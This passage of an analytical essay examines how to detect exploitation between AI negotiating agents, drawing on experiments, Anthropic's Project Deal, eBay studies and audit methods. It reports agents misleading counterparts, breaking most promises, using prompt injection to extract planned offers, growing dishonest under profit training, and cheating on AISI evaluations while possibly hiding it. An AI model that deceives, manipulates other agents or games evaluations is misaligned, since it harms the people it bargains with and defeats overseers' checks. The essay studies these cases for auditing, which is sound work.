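For the points contracts, Wyse and colleagues measured each player's net gain, the points it would receive minus the points it promised to pay. When Red used a take-it-or-leave-it ultimatum on an asymmetric board, its net gain averaged 7.4 points. When Red used deadline pressure, it gained an average of 1.3 points where both players depended on each other, but typically lost points on asymmetric boards.

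These averages don't measure the effect of the messages. Red could finish without Blue on the asymmetric boards, so it could expect a favourable contract whatever it wrote. It also always spoke first, and it secured about 60% of the negotiated points even on boards where it had no such advantage. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Red's average net gain on asymmetric boards was 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when they couldn't. The 12.9 covers contracts reached by any tactic and is well above the 7.4 average for contracts involving ultimatums. The comparison is rough because the 7.4 comes from all six models, but it leaves open whether ultimatums helped Red at all.

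The result for deadlines may also depend on which player mentioned them. A player with no other way to finish has the most to lose if time runs out, so Blue's position may have led it both to mention the deadline more often and to get worse terms. With only eight turns, "we're running out of time" could also be an accurate warning.

One negotiation on an asymmetric board shows how misleading a tactic can be as a measure of the outcome. Red opened by demanding 20 points for the single chip that Blue needed. Blue offered 5, Red said that this was too low for someone who couldn't finish alone, and they settled on 18, with Red promising nothing in return. Wyse and colleagues present this as a success for aggressive bargaining. If both players reach the goal in six moves, the scoring rules give these results:

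| | Score with no deal | Score with the deal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 | 70 − 5 + 18 = 83 | 13 |
| Blue | 0 | 20 + 11 × 5 − 18 = 57 | 57 |

Red's aggressive bargaining got it 19% of the surplus. The rules cap the payment at 20 points, so Red could not have gained more than 15 points from the contract. The case that either agent exploited the other is not very convincing, even though an analyst would suspect Red from its tactics alone and Blue from its larger share alone. Red's leverage was real, its statement about Blue's position was true, and Blue ended up much better off.

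In another game, nearly the same claim was false. Two copies of GPT-4.1 were playing on a mutually dependent board, where by definition neither player can finish alone. The copy playing Blue told the other, "I can get to the goal without trading." It then demanded a green chip on top of the two red ones it needed. Red could see the board and Blue's chips, but it replied that Blue's summary was correct and agreed to give Blue all three. Blue already had enough green chips to finish, so the extra one was worth 5 points to it.

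A coder would probably mark Red's and Blue's claims of independence as the same tactic, and would have to check the board to see that Red's was accurate and Blue's was false. Blue's claim looks more like muddled reasoning than a plan to deceive, because in the same message Blue listed the two red chips it was missing. The analyst can show that the claim was false and that Red accepted it, but would need to replay the game without the claim to find out whether Red lost the green chip because of it.

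### Friendly agents that take more

Hostile language is much easier to search for than false leverage. The best evidence on whether hostile language matters comes from the negotiation competition in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues. In June, MIT Sloan (2026) announced the paper's publication in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The 278 entrants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agents haggled over furniture and negotiated rental and employment contracts.

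GPT-4.5 scored the written instructions, not the resulting conversations, from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. One of the researchers independently rated a subset as a check. The researchers then fitted equations of this form:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

Here β₁ is the estimated change in the outcome for each extra point of warmth, holding dominance constant. The researchers also extracted features such as thanks, questions and positive language from every transcript.

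Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in the negotiations over several issues, while dominant agents earned more. Thanks, questions and positive language were more common in negotiations that ended in a deal, and long conversations were more common in those that failed. Warmth was not assigned at random, so entrants who wrote warm instructions may also have been better at writing instructions.

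Two entries show the problem with judging by tone. Many counterparts walked away from "The Art of the Deal", the ruthless agent. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to put rapport above everything and, according to GlobeNewswire, to use whatever it learned by listening to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It reached deals, claimed a lot of value for itself and left its counterparts with a good impression.

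A search for rude messages would flag the first agent and miss the second. It isn't clear that the second agent did anything wrong, since any negotiator may ask questions and listen. Its instructions make its friendliness look calculated, but a counterpart's log wouldn't include those instructions.

The counterpart's opinion of the deal is not much better as evidence. After each negotiation, the agents rated how fair and satisfying it had been. An agent that tricked its counterparts into revealing their plans ranked in the bottom 12% on these ratings, as it should if the ratings detect exploitation. But the agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations had the second-highest ratings, and it had been instructed to hide its reasoning and strategy from the other side.

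Frequent refusals don't reliably show that an agent's bullying failed, either. The purpose-built trading programs that Qian and colleagues tested made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, but they still extracted the largest surplus.

### Deception when one side knows more

Miceli-Barone and colleagues, whose agents misled far more often than they lied, also measured whether misleading their counterparts was profitable. Some agents knew both reservation values, while their counterparts knew only the range of the other side's value. Each pair had six rounds, and in each round both agents sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers ran 80 negotiations for each model in each information condition.

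GPT-5.2 graded the informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. These are the grades and the informed agent's share of the available surplus:

| Model | Informed seller's honesty | Its share | Informed buyer's honesty | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 29% | 1.02 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 28% | 1.01 | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 33% | 1.16 | 37% |
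| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 41% | 1.26 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 42% | 1.23 | 35% |

Every informed agent misled its counterpart, yet got less than half of the surplus. When both sides knew both values, the same models split the surplus almost evenly. The informed agents made concessions towards the ambitious prices that their uninformed counterparts had named, although game theory predicts that the informed side should gain from its advantage. The counterparts were slightly too trusting, with credulity grades between 2.25 and 2.69 on a scale where 2 is neutral, but this evidently didn't do them serious harm.

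A low honesty grade therefore can't replace a measurement of loss. But the results don't show that misleading statements are harmless. The informed agents might have done even worse if they had been candid, and testing that would require a version of the experiment that required candor from them.

Some false statements are easier to detect because the same log contains the evidence against them. In one version of the board game, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. When Qwen3-30B, a small open model, played first against GPT-4.1 on mutually dependent boards, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. An analyst with only GPT-4.1's log could check each of Qwen's promises against what Qwen did when the payment was due.

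This is about the clearest case in these experiments of objectionable means leading to a loss. When a contract on specific squares enforced the transfers, GPT-4.1's average rose to 48.5. But it isn't clear that Qwen was using a weakness in GPT-4.1. Qwen also broke 94% of its promises to copies of itself, and in those games both copies averaged only 5.8 points on the mutually dependent boards. Qwen seems to break promises whoever it plays, and GPT-4.1 happened to be a counterpart that kept making its own transfers.

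### Counterparts that learn what works

A more worrying counterpart would try different messages on a particular agent and keep only those that raise the counterpart's own profit. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* found language models open to anchoring and pressure from adversaries built to beat them. Ordinary training for profit can have a similar effect. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded agents only for the money they made, the agents got better deals but also became more dishonest, although nobody had asked them to deceive. When the buyer and seller were trained together, the sellers became aggressive and took more, and the two sides together gained less than untrained agents had.

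People can also do the learning on an agent's behalf. Entrants in the competition tested their instructions in a practice environment and revised them based on the results. This process produced one of the best agents at claiming value. It used prompt injection, which means sending text that the receiving model mistakes for instructions. Counterparts responded by disclosing the offers they planned to make, and the agent then held out for the best one.

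No one would try prompt injection on a person, so tactic lists drawn from human bargaining tend to leave it out. None of the ten tactics in the board-game study describes it. A coder limited to that list might record it as a harmless question, which is a good reason to include an "other" category and to read the messages placed in it. Prompt injection is otherwise fairly easy for the buyer's analyst to examine without the seller's records, because the buyer's log contains both the message and the disclosure that followed.

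Learning is harder to see in a single transcript. Over many negotiations, a seller's agent that is searching for a weakness should vary its approach at first and then settle on whatever worked, possibly using different approaches for buyers built on different models. Honest sellers also repeat a sales pitch that works, so the analyst needs to know why it works. One test is to have several other models reply to the seller's recorded messages in place of the buyer's agent. If most of them also raise their offers, the messages may just be persuasive. If only the buyer's model does, the seller has found a flaw in it, whether by searching or by luck.

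### How far to trust a model as judge

Language models do most of this labelling because nobody can read 180,000 transcripts. The judge that enforced contracts written in ordinary language, Qwen3-235B, had the lowest error rate in these studies. For every move in those games, it read the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered the move. It approved 1,155 moves, 3 of them wrongly, each time because it confused a square with one nearby.

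That is an error rate of 0.26% among the moves the judge approved, which leaves out any moves the judge wrongly refused. The task was also unusually easy, because the transcript contained everything needed to answer the question and the answer was a square on a grid.

Judgements about conduct or feeling are less exact. In the competition, the agents' ratings of their counterparts correlated at 0.58 with human ratings, so they account for about a third of the variation in those ratings. The honesty judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the five models it graded. The grades it gave itself fall within the range it gave the other four, which is mildly reassuring, but it could still have been too lenient or too harsh with all five.

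None of these figures measures how much a judge's verdict depends on wording. An analyst can test this by rewriting transcripts whose correct labels are known. The analyst can make a seller agent's threat to file a false report sound polite, or a legitimate ultimatum sound rude, while keeping every price and fact the same. A judge that changes its verdict in either case is reacting to tone. The analyst can also reword the judge's instructions, for example by changing the order of the definitions or replacing the word "threat" with a description of one, and check whether the verdicts change.

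A better judge won't help with claims about facts outside the log. A judge given only the buyer's log must return the same verdict whether an $88 bidder is real or invented, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave their judge both reservation values. An analyst who wants to use a similar judge on real deals should first have it grade some experimental transcripts twice, once with both values and once with only the buyer's. The difference between the two sets of grades would indicate how much the judge relies on information it won't have in real deals.

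The judge also needs a "can't tell" option. It can still check the seller's messages against each other. For example, a seller contradicts itself if it mentions an $88 bid on Wednesday and complains on Thursday that nobody else is interested. If the messages are consistent, the most useful answer is to name the missing record, which here is the seller's messages with other buyers between when talks stalled at $70 and the sale at $90.

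## Markets with real goods: Project Deal and inference without known values

When people trade real goods, such as a second-hand bicycle, each trader alone knows what the item is worth to them, unlike in a laboratory experiment. Project Deal, a market in which agents traded the belongings of Anthropic's employees, shows how much an analyst can still learn without knowing those values.

### Four copies of one market

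In December 2025, Anthropic gave each of 69 employees a budget of $100, which it paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. The agents' instructions came from interviews that lasted less than ten minutes each. A program then looped at random through the agents in a Slack channel, and each agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal on its turn.

The company ran this market four times at once, with the same people, belongings and instructions:

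| Run | Model behind each agent | Could participants watch? | Did goods change hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | Opus 4.5 | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time and Haiku 4.5 its smallest. Participants learned which run counted only after answering a survey about all four. The four runs together produced 782 deals. The 186 real deals came from run A and were worth just over $4,000.

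In runs B and C, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku, so any difference between the two groups should come from the models or from luck. Some people had Opus in one run and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could also compare each person's results with the two models. On average, they closed about two more deals with Opus. Items offered by an Opus agent were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell, though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

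### Isolating the effect on price

When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The two averages cover different goods, so part of the $5.55 gap may be because the first group contained more expensive items.

A better comparison uses the 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent. The same item brought $3.64 more on average with Opus. This still ignores which model acted for the buyer, so Anthropic also fitted an equation of this form to all 782 deals:

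price = item effect + run effect + a × (seller had Opus) + b × (buyer had Opus) + error

The item effect is a separate number for each item. It accounts for whatever makes a snowboard more expensive than a bag of ping-pong balls, so the estimates depend on how an item's price differed from its own price in other runs. The run effect accounts for anything that moved all the prices in one run. Everyone had Opus in runs A and D, so those runs provide no evidence about what happens when the model changes, but they improve the estimate of each item's usual price.

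Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but the estimates are imprecise. The published p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers.

According to this equation, an item would cost about $5.13 more if an Opus agent sold it to a Haiku agent than if a Haiku agent sold it to an Opus agent. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents. The price advantage therefore comes from having a better model than the other side.

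Anthropic warns that completed deals are not a random sample, and that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. Suppose one colleague would pay up to $30 for a lamp and another up to $18. An Opus agent that finds the first and sells for $25 has served its owner better than a Haiku agent that sells to the second for $16, but neither buyer's agent necessarily bargained badly. Unsold items could also make the gap look smaller than it was, if Haiku agents failed to sell the items on which they would have got the worst prices.

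### Why this is not yet exploitation

Project Deal gives good evidence that the people with Haiku were worse off than they would have been with Opus. This is a loss relative to something like the average-agent baseline. The laboratory studies of unequal models had found similar gaps. Random assignment shows that the model caused the loss, but an analyst also needs to know what the other agent did to cause it.

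The sale of the lab-grown ruby apparently involved little exploitation. The Opus agent asked $60 and sold it for $65, while the Haiku agent asked $40 and sold it for $35. Two thirds of the $30 gap in sale prices was already present in the asking prices, before any buyer had made an offer. The Haiku agent's owner lost money mainly because the agent priced the ruby too low, and the buyer may simply have been pleased to find a cheap ruby.

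The price equation can't show whether Opus agents took advantage of a weakness in Haiku agents. It estimates one effect for the seller's model and one for the buyer's, so it doesn't test whether Opus sellers gained more from Haiku buyers than from Opus buyers.

Anthropic doesn't report how often agents misled each other, although some of their statements were plainly untrue. While arranging a free day out with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving house. Another, instructed to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, told a seller that it had walked until its boots had holes in them. The cowboy's claim is unlikely to have deceived anyone, but a model counting false pleas of hardship could well include it.

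### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants had asked for an aggressive agent, a request their counterparts could cite as evidence of intent if they later complained. Claude identified these participants from the interviews, and Anthropic compared their results with everyone else's. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell. Those that did sell brought about $6 more, but these participants had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive agents paid an estimated 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference also well within the range of chance.

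These results are weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because nobody assigned the instructions at random. They also don't rule out a real effect, since the interval for aggressive buyers runs from paying about $3.40 less per item to paying $4.50 more, which includes a saving as large as the one from having Opus. Anthropic notes some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. Still, an instruction to lowball is poor evidence that an agent got an unusually good price.

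### What the $65 bicycle deal reveals

The sale of the broken folding bicycle illustrates how little a completed deal reveals about the two limits. The seller's agent suggested about $75. The buyer's agent, which was playing the cowboy, proposed to "meet in the middle at $55", although nobody had made the $35 offer that would put the middle there. The seller's agent then suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

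If neither agent went beyond its own limit, then

seller's minimum ≤ $65 ≤ buyer's maximum

The seller's agent proposed $65, so its minimum was no higher than that. The buyer's agent accepted, so its maximum was no lower. The $75 and the $55 add nothing, because a seller may ask for more than its minimum and a buyer may offer less than its maximum. Each limit therefore has a bound on one side only, and very different situations fit the same log:

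| Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Surplus | Seller's share at $65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $70 | $10 | 50% |
| $20 | $70 | $50 | 90% |
| $60 | $100 | $40 | 13% |

A failed negotiation can supply a missing bound. If the buyer's agent had walked away from $65 for good, its maximum would have been no higher than $65.

In another run, a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The owners' instructions had not changed. If their limits were also the same in both runs, the seller's minimum was at most $38 and the buyer's maximum was at least $65, so the surplus was at least $27. The buyer's agent had announced that it could spend up to $100, so the surplus was at most $100, assuming the seller would not have paid to get rid of the bicycle. The $27 difference between the two prices was therefore between 27% and 100% of the surplus. At $65, the seller received at least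 44% of the surplus.

These bounds apply to the limits that the agents acted on, which may differ from what the owners wanted. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. By accepting the deal, the agent showed that it considered the snowboard worth the price, but a second one was presumably worth much less to him.

The desk buyer's analyst has more to work with, because the buyer's instructions give one of the limits. The buyer was willing to pay up to $100 and paid $90, a gain of $10. The seller's minimum could be anything from $0 to $90, so the buyer's share of the surplus was between 10% and 100%. Suppose the analyst then finds that the same seller sold an identical desk for $75 the week before. If the seller's minimum has not changed, the surplus was at least $25 and the buyer's share was at most 40%. A single sale to another customer can therefore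 rule out an equal split, but it does not show exactly how unequal the split was.

### How economists use records of human haggling

Economists face the same problem with people and have studied it in much larger datasets. On eBay, a seller can list an item at a fixed price and invite offers. The buyer and seller then take turns, and in the years these studies cover, each could make up to three offers. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) uses data on more than 25 million listings on which a buyer made an offer. Buyers who chose slower shipping, which suggests patience, tended to pay less. Experience also helped buyers and sellers.

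Backus and colleagues found that people often proposed the midpoint between the two latest offers, as the bicycle seller's agent did. The other side was more likely to accept such a proposal than some offers that would have given it more money. People seem to treat the midpoint as fair, but the midpoint depends on the opening positions. If the bicycle seller had opened at $95 and the buyer had still said $55, the midpoint would have been $75. A negotiation with equal concessions throughout can therefore still divide the surplus very unequally.

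*How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024) applies the reasoning from the bicycle deal to 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products to learn about the limits themselves. Its basic assumption is that nobody offers or accepts a price worse than their limit, and nobody walks away from an offer better than their limit. A single negotiation seldom gives both an upper and a lower bound on a person's limit, but many negotiations together can bound the distribution of limits.

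Suppose that 100 people sell the same model of phone. Forty of them offer or accept a price of $150 or less, so at least 40% have a minimum price of $150 or less. Another 25 walk away from offers above $150, so at least 25% have a minimum above $150. The share of sellers with a minimum of $150 or less is therefore between 40% and 75%.

The basic assumption alone can't show how often a worthwhile deal falls through, because the proportion of pairs who could have traded profitably might be anything from the proportion who did trade to 100%. Freyberger and Larsen therefore add moderate assumptions, such as that buyers who open with higher offers tend to value the item more. For one popular phone, 27.6% of negotiations ended in a sale, but at least 50.8% of pairs could have gained from one. So at least 46% of the pairs who could have gained from a sale didn't agree on one (1 − 0.276 ÷ 0.508).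 For the median product, the figure was 37%.

They checked some of this against the secret thresholds at which some sellers had told eBay to accept or decline offers automatically. The estimates were consistent with those thresholds. Some stronger assumptions failed a different check because they produced lower bounds above the upper bounds.

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) infers buyers' and sellers' values from American wholesale used-car auctions. Dealers bid until one is left, and if the price is below the seller's secret reserve, the winner can bargain with the seller by phone. The bids reveal the distribution of the buyers' values, provided bidders drop out only when the price passes what the car is worth to them. The sellers' answers to the auction price put bounds on the sellers' values. In about 265,000 attempted sales, more than half of the failed negotiations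 were between parties who could have gained from a deal, and the failures wasted 12–23% of the possible gains.

### From lost deals to bargaining power

Bounds like these are more useful for measuring lost deals than for measuring who got more from the completed ones. Larsen and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, say that the earlier bounds are too wide to show how the parties divided the surplus. They propose a measure based on two extremes, one where the buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and one where the seller does:

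buyer's power = (actual gain − gain if the seller makes the offer) ÷ (gain if the buyer makes the offer − gain if the seller makes the offer)

All three gains are averages over many negotiations. If buyers would gain $500 when making the offers and $100 when receiving them, and they actually gain $356, their power is (356 − 100) ÷ (500 − 100) = 64%.

To calculate this, the researchers need the sellers' values, not just bounds on them. They assume that each seller chooses the best possible secret reserve price, so a slight change to it would leave the seller no better off. Suppose that raising the reserve slightly makes a seller 2 percentage points more likely to keep the car and lowers the expected payment by $170. If the seller is indifferent to that change, they must value the car at $170 ÷ 0.02 = $8,500.

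In 131,443 attempted sales by large companies, such as banks and rental firms, buyers had 64% of their maximum power and sellers had 62%. The total can exceed 100% because take-it-or-leave-it offers lose many deals that ordinary bargaining saves. When the seller was a car manufacturer, it had over 90% of its maximum power and buyers had only 4% of theirs, at least partly because more dealers were competing for those cars. Competition among buyers can help produce such a gap, so an analyst who found the same figures for a seller's AI agent should first check how many buyers it had.

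### Assumptions that fail for AI agents

Some of the agents that Bergemann and colleagues tested sold below their minimum, which violates the assumption that nobody accepts a price worse than their limit. This is a serious problem for detecting exploitation. If an agent with a $50 minimum sells for $45, an analyst using this method will infer that its minimum was $45 or less, and so can never detect that the agent sold at a loss. Agents may also quit when they should accept, which would distort the bounds in the opposite direction.

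The eBay study also assumes that each party's limit stays the same throughout a negotiation. To make this more plausible, Freyberger and Larsen removed every negotiation that overlapped with another by the same buyer or seller, which was 54% of their original data. An AI agent can easily haggle with dozens of sellers at once, so the same filter might leave very few of its negotiations.

Researchers can narrow the bounds by making stronger assumptions, under which different opening offers indicate different limits. These assumptions suit language models less well than people, because the models that Ríos and colleagues tested often opened at the same round number despite having different minimums. Many agents in a market may share one model and therefore the same habit, so collecting more logs won't average it out. The habit would also undermine Larsen and Zhang's method, which requires sellers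 to choose their reserve prices well.

Agents also talk more than the car dealers and most of the eBay users did. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) reports that when eBay's German site began letting desktop users add messages to their offers in 2016, failed negotiations fell by 14% among those who took up the option. Messages can change an agent's limit as well as the price. If the desk seller's agent persuades the buyer's agent that the desk is a rare design, the buyer's maximum might rise from $80 to $100. An analyst who reads only the offers would take $100 as the buyer's own valuation and conclude that a price of $90 left the buyer better off.

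Agents' owners often state their limits in advance, which makes their values easier to estimate. Project Deal's interviews recorded sellers' minimum prices, and Anthropic used them to measure how much of the range between minimum and asking price the aggressive sellers captured. Minimums given in a ten-minute chat may be guesses, but they were recorded before the bargaining began.

### What the owners thought of their deals

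Participants in Project Deal gave deals almost the same average fairness rating whether Opus (4.05) or Haiku (4.06) negotiated for them. The scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, the averages could match even if people represented by Haiku felt less fairly treated. Someone who felt cheated both when buying and when selling would rate some deals low and others high, and their average could still be near 4.

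The survey also asked people to rank the four runs by what they had bought and sold. Among the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. If the model made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. But with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant. If 61% of all such people preferred Opus, as in this sample, a survey of this size would find no significant preference more than four times in five.

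The finding that people with Haiku "didn't seem to notice" their disadvantage is plausible, but the survey could easily have missed some awareness of it. Participants saw the results of all four runs before they answered, so they had more information than most owners would. They may have cared more about which things they got than about paying $2 or $3 extra, especially as Anthropic had given them the money and the sellers were their colleagues.

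People notice unfairness when they experience it directly. The students who played against extortionate programs saw every move and payoff, and many stopped cooperating. An owner who receives a desk and a bill for $90 has seen none of the bargaining. The trained buyer's owner might be the least likely to complain, because each price was only slightly above the last. The patient seller's customer knows the deadline cost them money and may complain loudly, though the seller only waited.

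Whether owners complain is therefore weak evidence of whether deals were fair or exploitative. Complaints are better evidence of what a purchase was worth to the owner. The owner of two identical snowboards can explain that the second was not worth the price, which would not appear in any log of the negotiation. An owner can also state the most they would have paid, although someone who already regrets a purchase may name too low a figure. Neither answer shows the seller's minimum price or whether there was a rival bidder.

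Complaints from many owners about the same seller's agent would be more informative, particularly if the owners used different models and did not know each other. The analyst would still need to know how many deals the agent had made. Ten complaints are a reason to read the agent's logs closely if the seller has 20 customers, but may only reflect the volume of sales if it has 20,000.

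## Audits of interactions that no person observed

Agents' owners who see only the item and the bill have little reason to complain, so a marketplace or regulator that waits for complaints, rather than searching the logs, will miss a lot of exploitation. When two people haggle, somebody else often knows what is normal, such as a colleague who has heard the seller mention another buyer in every sale. Nobody has such memories of a sale between two agents, so an auditor has to work out what is normal from other logs, most of which belong to companies with no reason to share them.

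### Two halves of one record

To check the rival bid of $88, an auditor needs the seller's log as well as the desk buyer's. Reid and colleagues call it a "broken attribution chain" when nobody can link such records across two organisations. Even if the seller cooperates, the auditor may have to match two files that use different names for the same agents.

Auditors who have all the messages can still lack other evidence they need, such as the agents' instructions and private logs. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who looked for websites that AI agents had used to communicate with each other. The volunteers could read the agents' posts but couldn't trace most of the newly found sites to any company, so they didn't know whom to ask for the instructions or logs.

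Agents' identities are also less stable than those of human traders. An agent may exist for only one negotiation, and its owner can run many copies at once. If the trained buyer's counterpart had spread the 31 deals evenly over four accounts, each would have only seven or eight, and the steady climb in price would be much harder to see. A seller can also abandon an account with a bad reputation and open another. A good reputation isn't conclusive either, because an agent can build trust over many deals and then defect when the stakes are highest, which Reid and colleagues call "last-mile betrayal".

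An auditor can misread even the records from their own side of the interaction. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. An auditor who looked up the limit afterwards might conclude that the seller had pushed the agent into overspending. The log therefore needs to include the limit the agent was using when it agreed to the deal.

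### Why most flagged deals are innocent

Nobody can read every log in a large marketplace, so the first stage of an audit will be an automatic test. Consider 100,000 negotiations, of which 1% are exploitative by whatever definition the marketplace has chosen. The test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Exploitative | Not exploitative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
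| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, about 15%, are correct, because the 5% error rate applies to 99 times as many deals as the 90% detection rate. If the marketplace cancelled every flagged deal, it would undo more than five acceptable deals for each exploitative one.

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (r × c) ÷ (r × c + (1 − r) × w)

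where r is the proportion of deals that are exploitative, c the proportion of those that the test catches, and w the proportion of other deals that it wrongly flags. If r were 0.1%, fewer than 2% of flags would be right. If it were 10%, as it might be among the deals of a seller with many unconnected complaints, two thirds would be right. The same test can therefore be good evidence against one seller and nearly worthless against another.

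In practice, r is unknown, and the number of flags is a poor way to estimate it. The test above flags 5.85% of all deals. If w is really 5.5% instead of 5%, the same number of flags implies that only 0.4% of deals are exploitative. If w is 5.85%, none are. A marketplace that reported a 1% rate of exploitation based on this test could therefore be counting only false alarms.

### What a second test adds

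Running a second test with the same error rates on the 5,850 flagged deals would keep 810 of the exploitative ones and about 248 of the others, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be right. The second test would miss another 90 exploitative deals, bringing the total missed to 190. At 20 minutes per log, a person would need 1,950 hours to review the first set of flags and about 350 hours to review the second.

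This works only if the tests make their mistakes independently. If the first test wrongly flags an acceptable deal, the second must be no more likely to flag that deal than any other acceptable deal. Two tests that both react to a high price fail this condition, because both would flag the patient seller's deals. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the 4,950 deals that the first had wrongly flagged, 2,475 false alarms would remain and only 25% of flags would be correct. Two model judges that react to the same rude wording have the same problem.

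A pair of tests is more useful when each uses different evidence. For example, the first might look for unusually high prices, and the second might check whether the rival bidders a seller mentioned appear in its other conversations. A regret test on the buyer's moves would be less useful as the second test, because a buyer that overpays often has high regret too.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a comparable problem when it tests how well models can find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, because some models cheat. According to CyberScoop, AISI uses both language models and manual review to detect cheating, and warns that this may not always be enough because future models may hide their actions better. AISI manually reviews the transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and claims only that, to the best of its knowledge, its reported results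 include no undetected cheating.

Reviewers can't tell how many cases they missed from the number they detected. In the marketplace example, the first test missed 100 exploitative deals among the 94,150 it left unflagged, so a reviewer who read a random sample of 1,000 unflagged logs would expect to find about one. It would take less work to plant known cases, for instance by having a test agent invent rival bidders in some negotiations, and measure how many the screen catches. But the screen may catch planted lies more often than real ones, especially if the same people designed the screen and the lies.

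### Replaying a negotiation step by step

For a deal that survives both tests, the auditor can try to find out what the suspected conduct cost. Replaying the sale with the invented bidder would take five steps:

1. **Restore the state.** Load the same model versions, instructions and notes, and the conversation up to the message about the $88 offer. When an agent calls a tool, return the recorded result. A live search might show that the desk had already sold.
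2. **Run it unchanged.** Prices near $90 should come up reasonably often. If they almost never do, something is missing from the restored state or the original sale was a fluke.
3. **Change one thing.** Here, delete the sentence about the rival bid. Both agents then have to continue from that point afresh, because their later recorded messages were responses to the lie.
4. **Run both versions many times.** Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one run of each proves very little.
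5. **Compare all the results.** Failed talks count as a gain of zero for the buyer.

The replays with the lie might all end in a sale, at an average price of $86. Of the replays without it, 90% might end in a sale, at an average of $74, and the rest in no deal. The buyer values the desk at $100, so the average gain is $14 with the lie and 0.9 × $26 = $23.40 without it. The lie cost the buyer $9.40 on average.

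Subtracting $74 from the recorded $90 would give $16, which is too high. That figure leaves out the failed talks, and it includes the $4 by which bad luck raised this sale above the average price in replays with the lie. If sale prices typically vary by about $8 in either direction, the estimate would have a margin of error of about $6 with 20 runs of each version and about $2 with 200.

The $86 average might come from a buyer's agent that accepts the seller's claim half the time and pays $94, and otherwise ignores it and pays $78. Plotting all the prices would reveal these two groups, which the average hides.

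Replacing an agent works the same way, except that the replay should usually start from the first message, because a replacement that takes over halfway inherits the original agent's concessions. The inept desk buyer had already offered $85 and admitted to being very keen, so even an excellent negotiator taking over at that point would have saved little.

### When a replay is not trustworthy

Replay assumes that the auditor can still run the original agents. Providers update and retire models, and a newer version may respond differently to the same message. If the original version is gone, the unchanged replay in step 2 becomes more important, but passing it doesn't prove that the new version behaves like the original. The new version could reach the same average price when the lie is included but react quite differently when it is removed.

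The counterpart is the larger obstacle, because its owner may refuse to provide it. Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation without access can build a range of plausible counterparts to test against, such as other copies of its own agent. They warn that the results depend heavily on the organisation's assumptions about how real counterparts work. If the desk sale's price falls by $12 against one stand-in and by $1 against another, the auditor should report both numbers instead of averaging them.

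A shorter replay avoids some of this guesswork. The auditor reruns only the buyer's agent and stops after its next message. If the agent typically offers $84 after reading the false claim about a rival bid and $72 when that claim is removed, the lie raised its offer. The result doesn't show how the negotiation would have ended, so it is better evidence that the lie had an effect than of how much the seller should repay.

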